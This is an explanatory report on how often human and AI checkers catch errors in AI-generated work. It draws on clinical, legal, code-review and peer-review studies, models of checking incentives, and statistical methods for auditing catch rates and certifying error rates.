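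All the errors the AI reviewer missed were in lines it hadn't looked up. A warning to treat the 3% figure as unverified made little difference, and 17.5% of briefs still went out with a wrong figure. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer noted that the figure was unverified but didn't check anything.

A second test supports the search model less well. Lijo gave the AI reviewer various true error rates, and the average number of lookups rose with the error rate, as the model predicts. But in 96% of the 120 reviews, the reviewer checked either every line or none. It usually checked nothing at an error rate of 2% and always checked everything at 10% or above. Partial checks would have been useful, because in a separate test a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors. The reviewer seems to have weighed a full check against the expected harm without considering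 partial checks.

The experiment couldn't properly test whether the escape rate stays constant as the AI improves. Nine lookups were enough to find every error, so no errors escaped once the reviewer decided to check. In Lijo's model, some errors can still escape however long the reviewer searches.

Lijo, an independent researcher, used only one reviewer model on one kind of task, and his study was large enough to detect only big effects. He fixed the hypotheses before the main run but didn't file them with an outside registry. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. He had planned to compare the two, but the drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. By the auditing rule above, that puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence, so its work didn't need reviewing at these prices.

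The results are not direct evidence about people, who are seldom given a written price for each check. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* provides related evidence on people. It models how greater AI accuracy can reduce human effort and describes a field experiment with 181 recruiters. According to Harvard D3, recruiters with a less accurate AI were less likely to automatically choose the candidate it recommended.

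### When someone else bears the harm

Lijo's reader counts all the time lost to an escaped error, even if someone else loses it. Many checkers have less at stake. If a clerk loses only 60 of the 600 minutes, checking saves the clerk time only when the error rate is above 5/(60 − 10), or 10%, instead of 0.85%. The clerk would not check an AI that makes errors in 5% of its drafts, and 50 errors per 1,000 drafts would escape instead of 8.5.

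Huang and colleagues build their model around this conflict of interest. The worker chooses whether to delegate a task to the AI and how hard to check the result. Workers catch more errors when they put in more effort, with diminishing returns, and some catch more than others for the same effort. The institution cares more than the worker about whether the result is right, and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort.

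In the paper's main example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand and the AI gets 65% right. A right answer instead of a wrong one is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which subtracts 30% of the worker's effort from its own payoff. If a worker can't detect any of the AI's errors and doing a task by hand takes one unit of effort, delegating saves that unit. But it also lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 1.4 units for the worker, so the worker does the task by hand.

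If a new version of the AI gets 70% right, the worker loses only 0.7 units in success by delegating, which is less than the effort saved, and so hands over every task. The share of correct work the institution receives falls from 75% to 70%. The institution loses 1.3 units per task through the extra errors and saves 0.3 in effort. With these numbers, the AI leaves the institution worse off than it would be without it whenever the AI's accuracy is between about 68% and 74%. Below that range the worker ignores the AI, and above it the AI is good enough to use unchecked.

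The worker in this example knows how accurate the AI is and makes a sensible choice given their own stake in the result. Delegating to the AI without checking its work makes errors more common only if the AI is less accurate than the person it replaces.

Small differences in checking skill can also lead to very different behaviour. For example, two workers might have access to the original AI, which is 65% accurate, and each need one unit of effort to do a task by hand. One is slightly below a critical level of checking skill and does everything by hand. The other is slightly above it, so they delegate everything, check the output, and catch about 35% of the AI's errors. The switch is abrupt because every task offers the same gain from delegation, so a worker who benefits from delegating one task benefits from delegating them all. The second worker's results are right about 74% of the time,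 slightly less often than if they had worked by hand, so being slightly better at checking has made them slightly less useful to the institution. Workers with much greater checking skill do better with the AI than without it.

Huang and colleagues vary many of their assumptions, and in every version some workers still delegate when the institution would be better off if they didn't. If delegation becomes harder the more of it a worker does, some workers delegate only part of their work and the switch to delegation is gradual. If the first moments of checking detect very little, checking effort jumps from zero to a substantial amount. If workers have too little time to do the task by hand, they may delegate without checking even though they would have preferred not to. A worker who thinks the AI is right 70% of the time when it is right 65% of the time delegates more, and the harmful range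 grows.

The model shows that this can happen, but not how often. Huang and colleagues chose the numbers in their illustration to make the effects visible and did not estimate how large the effects are in any real workplace.

### Paying people to look

An institution could try to correct the conflict by paying for accurate results, but this becomes expensive as the AI improves. When the AI is nearly always right, a worker who does nothing earns almost the same accuracy bonus as one who checks carefully (Yin, Su and Li, 2026, *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*).

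A simple version of the model shows how quickly the required bonus grows as the AI becomes more accurate. Let effort e, from 0 to 1, be the share of AI errors the worker detects, and let its cost to the worker be e²/2. If the AI errs with probability p and each right answer earns a bonus B, more effort raises the worker's expected bonus at the rate p × B, so the worker chooses e = p × B. Catching half the errors costs the worker only 0.125 in effort, but to get it the employer must offer a bonus of 5 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time. The employer pays this bonus on nearly every task.

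Spot checks don't solve the problem, because a random sample of a very accurate AI's output also contains few errors. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the payment needed to maintain a given level of effort grows without limit as errors become rarer, although better-designed rules may slow the growth.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes earlier research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on the same problem. They conclude that a company may rationally delay adopting a better AI, accept its occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people alert. They also argue that companies benefit from an AI that is predictably strong on some tasks and weak on others, because people then know where to look. Well-calibrated confidence would have a similar effect.

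Institutions can also reward checking directly. Huang and colleagues find that a bonus for verification effort narrows the range of conditions in which delegation harms the institution, if the institution can observe that effort. When it can't, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a small share of tasks and paying the worker a bonus for each one corrected. In the simple version of their model, planting errors in 5% of tasks with a bonus of 10 leads the worker to catch half of all errors, however rare the AI's own errors become. The expected bonus is 0.25 per task, compared with about 50 under the accuracy scheme when the AI is wrong 1% of the time. The scheme works only if workers can't tell planted errors from real ones, because otherwise they would correct the planted errors and ignore the rest.

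## How many errors do human checkers catch?

Researchers usually measure a catch rate by planting errors in an AI's output and counting how many the checkers notice or correct. In most of these experiments, people who read a fluent draft or recommendation without special help caught between a fifth and a half of the errors. They did better when they had specific questions to answer and could see the evidence for each answer. Most of the experiments are small, and most come from medicine.

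### Doctors and drafted replies

The experiment closest to the housing office appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. The average doctor caught about 33% of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four.

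Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not address urgent signs of a blood clot. The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited each draft without correcting the error. An evaluator who took edits as a sign of careful checking would overestimate the catch rate.

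Four errors are a small sample of what an AI can get wrong, and the replies weren't for real patients. Doctors might read more carefully in a real clinic, or less carefully at the end of a long day. Errors were also unusually common, appearing in 22% of the drafts.

Clinic staff ignore most AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyses the activity logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The AI also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to review. Replies still went out about 7% faster. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, with mixed results on whether the drafts save time. In one pilot, doctors spent longer reading and no less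 time replying. In another, clinicians saved no time but felt less overloaded.

Low use limits the harm, because an unused draft can't mislead a patient. But these studies don't show how many errors remained in the drafts that staff did send. Neither does a much larger study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which measured how much editing AI drafts need. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, the AI suggested that a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea might need to adjust her diet while taking a reflux drug. Her doctor deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant. Tim Burdick, a physician and one of the researchers, guesses that drafts help substantially only when doctors have to edit less than 30% of the text. Figures like these help to estimate how much work it takes to correct drafts, but the catch rate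 has to come from experiments in which somebody knows where the errors are.

### When the AI's advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Training does not stop AI errors from misleading human checkers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The leading diagnosis in this group was right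 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for doctors who received error-free suggestions.

If the errors lowered accuracy only in the three cases that contained them, accuracy in those cases was about 62%. The catch rate was probably lower, because doctors who never saw the wrong suggestion could be right without catching an error. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT. If the rest did as well as the group with error-free suggestions, roughly half of those who saw a wrong suggestion still reached the right diagnosis.

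Experience helps more, but even experienced checkers miss many errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. When it was correct, both groups gave the correct rating about 80% of the time.

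People can miss most of an AI's errors and still do much better with it than without it. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, the AI was wrong in 12% of cases, and readers caught only 30% of its missed abnormalities and 24% of its false alarms. Yet their AUC, which measures how well they ranked abnormal cases above normal ones, rose from 69% to 90% with the AI. The AI was right so much more often than the unaided readers that its help outweighed the errors they didn't catch.

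Some of the AI errors that human checkers miss would have happened without the AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists read the same cases with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of them, so they caught at most 23% of its errors. In 81 of those 93 readings, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so only 12 right diagnoses became wrong. If the alternative to the AI is an unaided pathologist, blaming the AI for all 93 errors overstates the harm almost eightfold.

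Other studies report much smaller numbers, but these aren't comparable because they are percentages of all assessments or trials, including those where the AI was right. Subtracting them from 100% therefore does not give a catch rate. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

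Few experiments report both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports both for an AI that scores teaching videos. The researchers showed 12 experts the AI's scores after secretly replacing 26 of them with wrong ones. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the right ones. Using the values in the housing example, a clerk with those rates would raise System X's score from 120 to 216 but lower System Y's from 650 to 519, because Y has so few errors to catch.

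### Breast screening with radiologists in place

Outcome trials can show whether people and AI do better together without a count of the AI's errors. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial covered here, which included 105,934 women in Sweden. In one group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

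The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and 1.5% of healthy women in each group had a false alarm. Because the AI group had more cancers detected and no more false alarms, its net benefit is higher at every threshold, even before counting the reading time radiologists saved.

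The trial supports using this AI with radiologists, but its results don't show how many of the AI's errors they caught. Even a high catch rate wouldn't have guaranteed a good result. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when the wrong first opinion came from an AI as when it came from a person. Final accuracy was still lower with an AI first reader (80.8%) than with a human one (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

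### Errors that are hard to see

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, distinguishes two kinds of error in AI-drafted legal documents. An error of commission is something wrong in the text, such as an invented case or a misquoted judgment, which a lawyer can look up. An error of omission is something missing, such as a precedent that the court has to follow. Nothing in the draft shows that it is missing, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research that the AI was supposed to save. Checking for omissions therefore takes about as much effort as doing the work by hand.

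People don't always check for errors, even when they are easy to look up. Williams cites a database of more than 2,200 incidents involving AI hallucinations in court cases. The database doesn't give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers removed before filing. Williams finds that existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail, but not how easily people notice the failures.

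Omissions are easier to catch when the checker has the original request. The doctors in Biro's experiment could read the child's symptoms in the parent's message, but 15 of the 20 still missed the ketoacidosis. At least 13 missed each of the other errors, including the misspelt medicine, so the omissions were not much harder to catch than the rest. The experiment included only four errors, too few to show how much difference the kind of error makes.

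Larger errors are easier to notice. Dong and colleagues' experts caught 29% of the planted scores that were two points off on a five-point scale, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. They also caught more of the excessive praise (51%) than of the excessive criticism (40%). Similarly, a clerk checking a town's housing letters might notice a hearing date in the wrong year but miss one in the wrong week.

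Fluent language may also hide errors, since a confident tone can make the content seem more certain than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but finds no study that tested it directly. Researchers could do so by giving checkers the same error in polished and clumsy prose.

### Rare errors and full queues

Biro and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, catch rates may be lower in practice than in experiments, where errors are unusually common. In the experiments with doctors and radiologists, 22% to 50% of the drafts or suggestions were wrong. The lung pathologists, whose AI was wrong in only 2.3% of readings, had one of the lowest catch rates. But lung pathology differs from answering messages in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence.

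Breast screening is evidence that people can find rare problems. Judging by the Swedish figures, only about 7 in 1,000 women in the group without AI had a cancer, yet the radiologists found nearly three quarters of the cancers. But finding cancers was their whole job, and two trained people looked at every image, so the result may not apply to a clerk who also has to answer the phone.

Time pressure can make errors worse without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, wrong advice overturned experts' correct judgements in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth when they were short of time. Direct evidence on fatigue is harder to find. *Medical Economics* lists burnout and workload among the possible reasons for the doctors' misses, but the experiment didn't compare tired doctors with rested ones.

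Human checkers can miss serious errors when their caseload is heavy. Attorneys at a Los Angeles court have about four minutes to check a debt collection case in which the defendant hasn't responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* examined 92 such cases and found six with defects that should have prevented a judgment. The court had rejected none of the six. In the experiment that followed, law students working without AI rejected 73% of the cases with defects this serious. They had up to ten minutes per case, a checklist and 80 minutes of training. Six cases are too few to estimate how often the court catches such defects, but the contrast suggests that results from a well-run experiment may not carry over to a busy office.

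When the review queue grows, some work goes through with no human check. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Proposed code changes roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many as before without commenting.

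He et al. did not measure a catch rate. If reviewers caught half the faults in the changes they reviewed, the drop in human review coverage alone would have cut the overall human catch rate from about 45% to 34%. Automated review expanded from 19% to 84% of changes over the same period and may have offset that loss. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, that measure excludes faults that nobody has noticed yet.

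AI authorship did not make reviewers at the company less likely to review a change, so the problem seems to have been the volume of work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in public AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of others, with a median gap of about eight percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap. For the most heavily automated contributors, however, the share of changes that another person reviewed dropped below 30%.

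### What improves checking

The law students did better still with help from an AI that assessed each legal requirement separately and quoted the passages supporting its recommendation, so they could compare the two. Their accuracy in judging the requirements rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they spent 26% less time on each one.

| Type of defect | Number in the test | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
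|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent a judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% |
| Should reduce the amount owed | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Needs a corrected filing | 44 | 86% | 89% |

The students with AI also wrongly rejected fewer valid cases overall. They saved the most time on requirements that meant searching many pages for a particular fact. On the requirement to trace who had owned the debt, which needed more reasoning, students caught only three of the six defects with or without the AI.

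The design probably helped for two reasons. A checklist helps reviewers notice some omissions, because a reviewer who has to find proof of the last payment will see if there isn't any. Quotations make the answer quick to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations of its reasoning don't reliably help. Explanations sometimes make people trust a wrong answer more.

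Asking people for their own judgement first may also protect them from the AI's errors. In Dong and colleagues' study, experts scored every video before they saw the AI's scores. Of the 312 ratings where the AI's score was a planted error, the experts revised only about a fifth, and 17% of those revisions (about 11 ratings) moved towards the error. But the experts had already done the whole job by then, so the AI could not save them any time.

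AI systems can do some of the checking. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best single system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the general-purpose models caught 91, and adding the commercial tools raised the total to 93. Combining models helped because they missed different errors. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

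Litvak tested models from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. But a higher catch rate can still mean more work for people. The best single system caught 71 planted errors and made 512 comments on the ten papers. The models listed in the results made more than 3,200 comments in total, including duplicates. Many of the comments that didn't identify planted errors may still be right, since real papers have faults too, but Litvak did not check them. *To Err Is Human* (2025) did check the alarms raised by an earlier AI checker and found that 263 of 316 were real mistakes. That checker caught 60% of 90 planted errors.

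AI reviewers differ widely in how many errors they catch. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark of errors planted in scientific papers, two specialised reviewers built on open models caught less than 3% of the errors. Of the errors the benchmark calls general issues, the best systems caught 82% in astrophysics papers and 84% in machine learning papers. Three of the stronger systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtlest errors. In Lijo's experiment, the catch rate also depended on effort, rising from about a third to 48% when the AI reviewer was allowed three lookups instead of one.

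### What catch rate can an evaluator assume?

The results of these studies vary too much to support one standard catch rate, but an evaluator can calculate net benefit at both ends of a plausible range. The ranges below are judgements based on the studies, not statistical estimates.

| How the checking works | Catch rate to try |
|---|---|
| A person reads a fluent draft or recommendation without special help | 20–50% |
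| A trained person answers specific questions, with time to read the cited evidence | 50–90% |
| One strong AI system looks for errors in a text | 60–85% |
| Several different AI systems look, and someone pools their findings | about 90% |
| A person reads only the output, and the error is something missing from it | close to 0% |
| Nobody opens the output | 0% |

The top row applies to the housing office's clerk, to doctors who review drafted messages and to specialists who see an AI's diagnosis before forming their own. The second row rests mainly on the law students, who were looking for defects in court filings. The students also caught most of the AI's own mistakes, but that result is based on few cases per requirement.

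The 85% for a single AI system comes from one type of error, so it is an optimistic upper limit. All the rates for AI checkers count errors found, but a person still has to act on each flag. Chohlas-Wood's food-aid simulation assumed that reviewers would correct 80% of flagged errors, and he also tested other rates. AI-only review brought 17 jurisdictions below the error limit at 60%, and 21 at 100%. A flag shows the reviewer where to look, so 80% may be realistic. But given how often people miss errors in other settings, 40% would have been worth testing too.

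These studies don't measure how often checkers catch AI errors in legal drafting or code review. For those tasks, an evaluator could try catch rates from 0% to 90% and report where the decision changes. Sometimes the decision is the same at every likely rate. For example, the housing office should prefer System Y at every catch rate from 20% to 80%, as long as an error that checkers miss is at least as bad as writing three extra letters.

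## How can a catch rate be measured?

An office can measure its own checkers' catch rate instead of relying on published experiments, but its ordinary records aren't enough. They show which outputs a checker rejected and whether each rejection was right, but not how many of the accepted outputs were wrong. Screening tests in medicine present the same problem. Patients who test positive usually have a definitive examination, but most who test negative don't. If researchers analyse only the patients who were examined, they leave out most of the missed cases, and the test seems to catch more disease than it does. Epidemiologists call this verification bias.

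### Counting the errors that got through

Suppose a checker reads 1,000 outputs and rejects 100, of which 80 are wrong. An auditor then examines a random 90 of the 900 accepted outputs and finds 4 wrong. The auditor looked at a tenth of the accepted outputs, so all 900 probably contain about 40 errors. The checker therefore caught an estimated 80 of 120 errors, or 67%. Counting only the 4 missed errors that the auditor found would overstate the catch rate as 80 out of 84, or 95%.

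The same mistake overstates how often the checker rejects right outputs. Of the 106 outputs verified as right, the checker had rejected 20, or 19%. Scaling up the audit puts the total number of right outputs at about 880, which lowers the rejection rate to 2.3%.

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983, in *Assessment of diagnostic tests when disease verification is subject to selection bias*. For a checker, it is:

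Catch rate = (R × wR)/(R × wR + A × wA)

R and A are the numbers of rejected and accepted outputs. wR is the share of verified rejected outputs that were wrong, and wA is the share of audited accepted outputs that were wrong. In the example, the estimated catch rate is (100 × 0.8)/(100 × 0.8 + 900 × 4/90).

*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) derives the formula for the catch rate from Bayes' rule. The catch rate is the chance that the checker rejects an output, given that it is wrong. An audit measures the chance that an output is wrong, given that the checker accepted or rejected it, and Bayes' rule converts this into the catch rate.

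The correction can be large. *The importance of work up verification bias correction* covers 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, of whom only 471 also had the definitive examination of their arteries. Among those 471, the scan appeared to catch 98% of heart disease, but the corrected figure was 82%. Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

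The formula assumes that wrong accepted outputs are no more likely to be audited than right ones. Alonzo gives an example where this kind of assumption may not hold, from a Spanish-led study of chest pain. A stress test of the heart was negative for 407 patients, and doctors sent only 28 of them for the definitive examination. Fifteen of the 28 (54%) had heart disease. The correction applies that rate to all 407, which lowers the test's estimated catch rate from 74% to 24%. But if the doctors chose those 28 because their symptoms were worrying, the other patients were probably healthier and 24% is too low. Without any assumption about the unexamined patients, the catch rate could be anywhere from 10% to 83%.

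De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that the data can't show whether the assumption holds, because the relevant information is missing. An office can avoid the problem by auditing outputs chosen at random. If a manager had instead picked 90 outputs that looked odd, the checker's catch rate could be anything from 9% to 95%.

The selection doesn't have to be uniform. An auditor could examine one in five of the outputs with low stated confidence and one in twenty of the rest, then count each error found in the first group as five and each in the second as twenty.

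A high share of right answers among accepted outputs doesn't mean that the catch rate is high. In the example, 96% of accepted outputs are right although a third of the errors escaped. *Verify What Matters* (2026) measures an AI that checks generated videos. People reviewed all 1,177 of its checks, including the 1,146 where it had found nothing wrong. They agreed with 99.7% of those 1,146, but the AI had caught only about 90% of the faults. The 90% is a rough estimate because it depends on only about three missed faults.

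### How precise is the estimate?

Finding 4 errors in 90 outputs is weak evidence about the other 810. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 1.2% to 11%, or 11 to 99 wrong outputs among the 900. The catch rate could therefore be from about 45% to 88%. With four times as many audited outputs and the same share of errors, the interval for the catch rate would still run from about 56% to 78%.

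A wide interval can still be enough to choose between systems. If the housing office's clerk catches the same share of errors from both systems, System Y is better at any catch rate below about 95%, which covers the whole interval. The uncorrected estimate of 95% would have made the two systems look equally good.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show that a single case can greatly change the corrected catch rate. In their example of 500 patients, finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the corrected rate from 77% to 87%. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients in which doctors verified a tenth of the results. The estimates of how well the test ranked patients were no more precise than those from a fully verified study of 100 patients, and their nominal 95% confidence intervals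 contained the true value only 77% of the time.

An audit that finds no errors is especially easy to misread because the formula then gives a catch rate of 100%. Cronin and Vickers discuss a study of PSA screening that found no cancers in younger men with very low PSA, but few of these men had a biopsy. Using data from a trial that offered biopsies regardless of PSA level, they estimate that the group contained well over 100 cancers. An exact calculation of the confidence interval shows the uncertainty, but resampling the data, a common method, doesn't, because every resample also contains zero missed cases. If the auditor had found no errors in 90 accepted outputs, the office could say with 95% confidence only that its checker catches at least 73% of errors.

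### Four ways to look for missed errors

An office can audit accepted outputs, ask a second person to check the same work, wait for complaints, or plant errors and see how many the checker finds. The table applies each method to the checker who caught 80 of 120 errors, a true catch rate of 67%. The flaws it assumes for each method are invented but plausible.

| Method | Flaw | Measured catch rate |
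|---|---|---|
| Audit of every accepted output | The auditor notices 80% of the errors | 71% |
| Second checker | Finds 60% of the errors the first checker caught, but only 30% of those the first missed | 80% |
| Waiting for complaints | People report a quarter of the escaped errors | 89% |
| Planted errors | They escape a third as often as real errors | 89% |

The main advantage of **blind audits** is that they measure errors that actually occur. The auditor shouldn't know what the checker decided, so the office should mix some rejected outputs into the sample. Auditors also miss some errors and flag some correct outputs. If they wrongly flag 2% of the correct outputs in the example, they count about 17 extra errors, and the measured catch rate falls to 58%. Having a second person review everything the auditor flags would remove many of these.

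Lijo recommends auditing finished work from people with and without AI to find out whether AI makes the work better or worse. An audit that misses the same share of errors in both groups understates the difference between them but can't create one. The comparison can mislead if the audit is better at finding the kind of error that one group makes.

**A second, independent checker** makes it possible to estimate the first checker's catch rate without an answer key. The estimate is the share of the second checker's finds that the first checker also found. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The estimated catch rate is too high when both checkers overlook the same subtle errors. In Litvak's test, counting only the 93 errors that at least one AI system found would have raised the best system's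 score from 71% to 76%, because it would have left out the seven errors that every system missed.

**Complaints** cost the office nothing to collect, but they arrive late and leave out errors that nobody notices or reports. Medical studies have a similar bias when researchers examine patients who test positive but only follow up those who test negative. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple test for elbow fractures, in which patients try to straighten the arm. Patients who failed had an X-ray, while those who passed were supposed to get a phone call about a week later. Some who passed had X-rays anyway, and de Groot and colleagues used these to correct the results. After the correction, the share of passing patients who had no fracture fell below the 97% that the test needed to be useful.

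Follow-up can still be the more relevant measure. De Groot and colleagues note that for appendicitis, the relevant question may be whether the patient recovers without surgery rather than whether a microscope would show inflamed cells. Similarly, a misspelt street name that no tenant notices may not be worth counting, but a wrong date that makes a tenant miss a hearing is, even if the tenant never learns whose mistake it was.

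**Planted errors** are the easiest way to get a precise figure, because the evaluator knows where every error is. About 100 independent attempts to catch a planted error are enough to estimate the catch rate to within ten percentage points. But planted errors can be easier to find than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve AI models reviewed code for computer chips and missed 28 of 504 real bugs, which an AI had made while writing the code, but only 9 of 504 bugs planted in the same designs. A planted bug typically changed one visible symbol, whereas the real bugs were part of code generated to look right. The models rejected about a fifth of the correct designs in both conditions, so planting inflated the catch rate but not the false-alarm rate.

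The answer key can be wrong too. In *RTLReviewBench*, most models appeared to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one source until the researchers audited the simulations used to decide which designs were faulty. The high miss rate came largely from mistakes in the key.

Planted errors can also be harder than real ones, because the evaluator chooses them. Litvak's first set was so easy that the benchmark was useless for comparing models, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, most systems caught more errors as the errors became more blatant. An evaluator could weight each type of error by how common it is in real work, but Litvak had no data on that. He considered estimating how common each type is from the errors that AI reviewers find, scaled up by how often they miss that type. This fails for types they never find, because a count of zero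 stays zero when scaled up.

Gan and Gan recommend planting the kinds of error that the organisation has said its staff must be able to detect. The measured catch rate then applies only to those kinds. The organisation also has to keep planted errors rare enough that checkers don't become unusually alert, and remove any missed ones before the work goes out.

Evaluators must also decide what counts as a catch. Dong and colleagues counted a planted score as caught if an expert rated their own agreement with it at 2 or below. Lijo counted a wrong figure as caught only if the reviewer corrected it to the true value. A looser definition raises the catch rate and usually the false-alarm rate too.

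Gan and Gan use signal detection theory to separate the ability to recognise errors from the willingness to reject work. Their measure of ability, d′, is z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. In one organisation they model, staff working without the automated checker catch 50% of errors with 5% false alarms, which gives a d′ of about 1.6. By the same formula, equally able staff would catch about 79% if they were strict enough to raise 20% false alarms.

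### How many audits are enough?

An organisation that wants to stop checking needs to know that errors are rare, whatever its checkers' catch rate. If an AI's error rate is q, the chance that n randomly chosen drafts are all right is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean audit leaves plausible:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

This approximation is called the rule of three. A clean audit of 100 drafts bounds the error rate at about 3%, and a clean audit of 3,000 bounds it at about 0.1%. Under the exact formula, an office needs 352 clean drafts to certify an error rate below Lijo's limit of 0.85%. If it finds one error, it needs about 560 drafts in total, and if it finds two, it needs about 740. The office should set the sample size in advance, because an auditor who keeps sampling until the result looks good will sometimes certify a bad system.

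A good system can easily fail such a test. If the true error rate is 0.5%, well below the limit, the chance that all 352 drafts are right is only 17%. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is 70%. An office that expects an error rate near the limit should plan a much larger audit that allows some errors. The certificate covers only the kind of work the office audited, and a new version of the AI needs a new certificate.

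Measuring a catch rate by blind audit takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If an AI errs in 1% of its outputs and a checker catches half of those errors, an auditor would have to examine about 3,200 accepted outputs to find 16 missed errors, the number used to calculate the interval of 56% to 78% above. Planting errors avoids this work, so an office could use planted errors for routine measurement and run an occasional blind audit to check whether they resemble real errors.

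### Does auditing get harder as AI gets better?

Stated confidence tells an office which drafts it can leave unread, so the office needs to audit calibration as well. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, argues that this becomes harder as errors become rarer. The quantity to estimate is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Wang derives a floor for the error in that estimate, which holds for the worst case whatever method the auditor uses:

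Floor ≈ (L × ε/m)^(1/3)

Here ε is the AI's error rate and m is the number of answers the auditor has marked right or wrong. L limits how quickly the gap can change from one confidence level to the next.

The cube root comes from balancing two errors in measuring calibration. An auditor sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and compares each bin's confidence with its accuracy. With B bins, this misses differences within each bin, causing an error of about L/B. Using more bins reduces that error but leaves fewer answers in each bin, which adds random error of about √(ε × B/m). The floor is the error at the number of bins where the two errors are equal.

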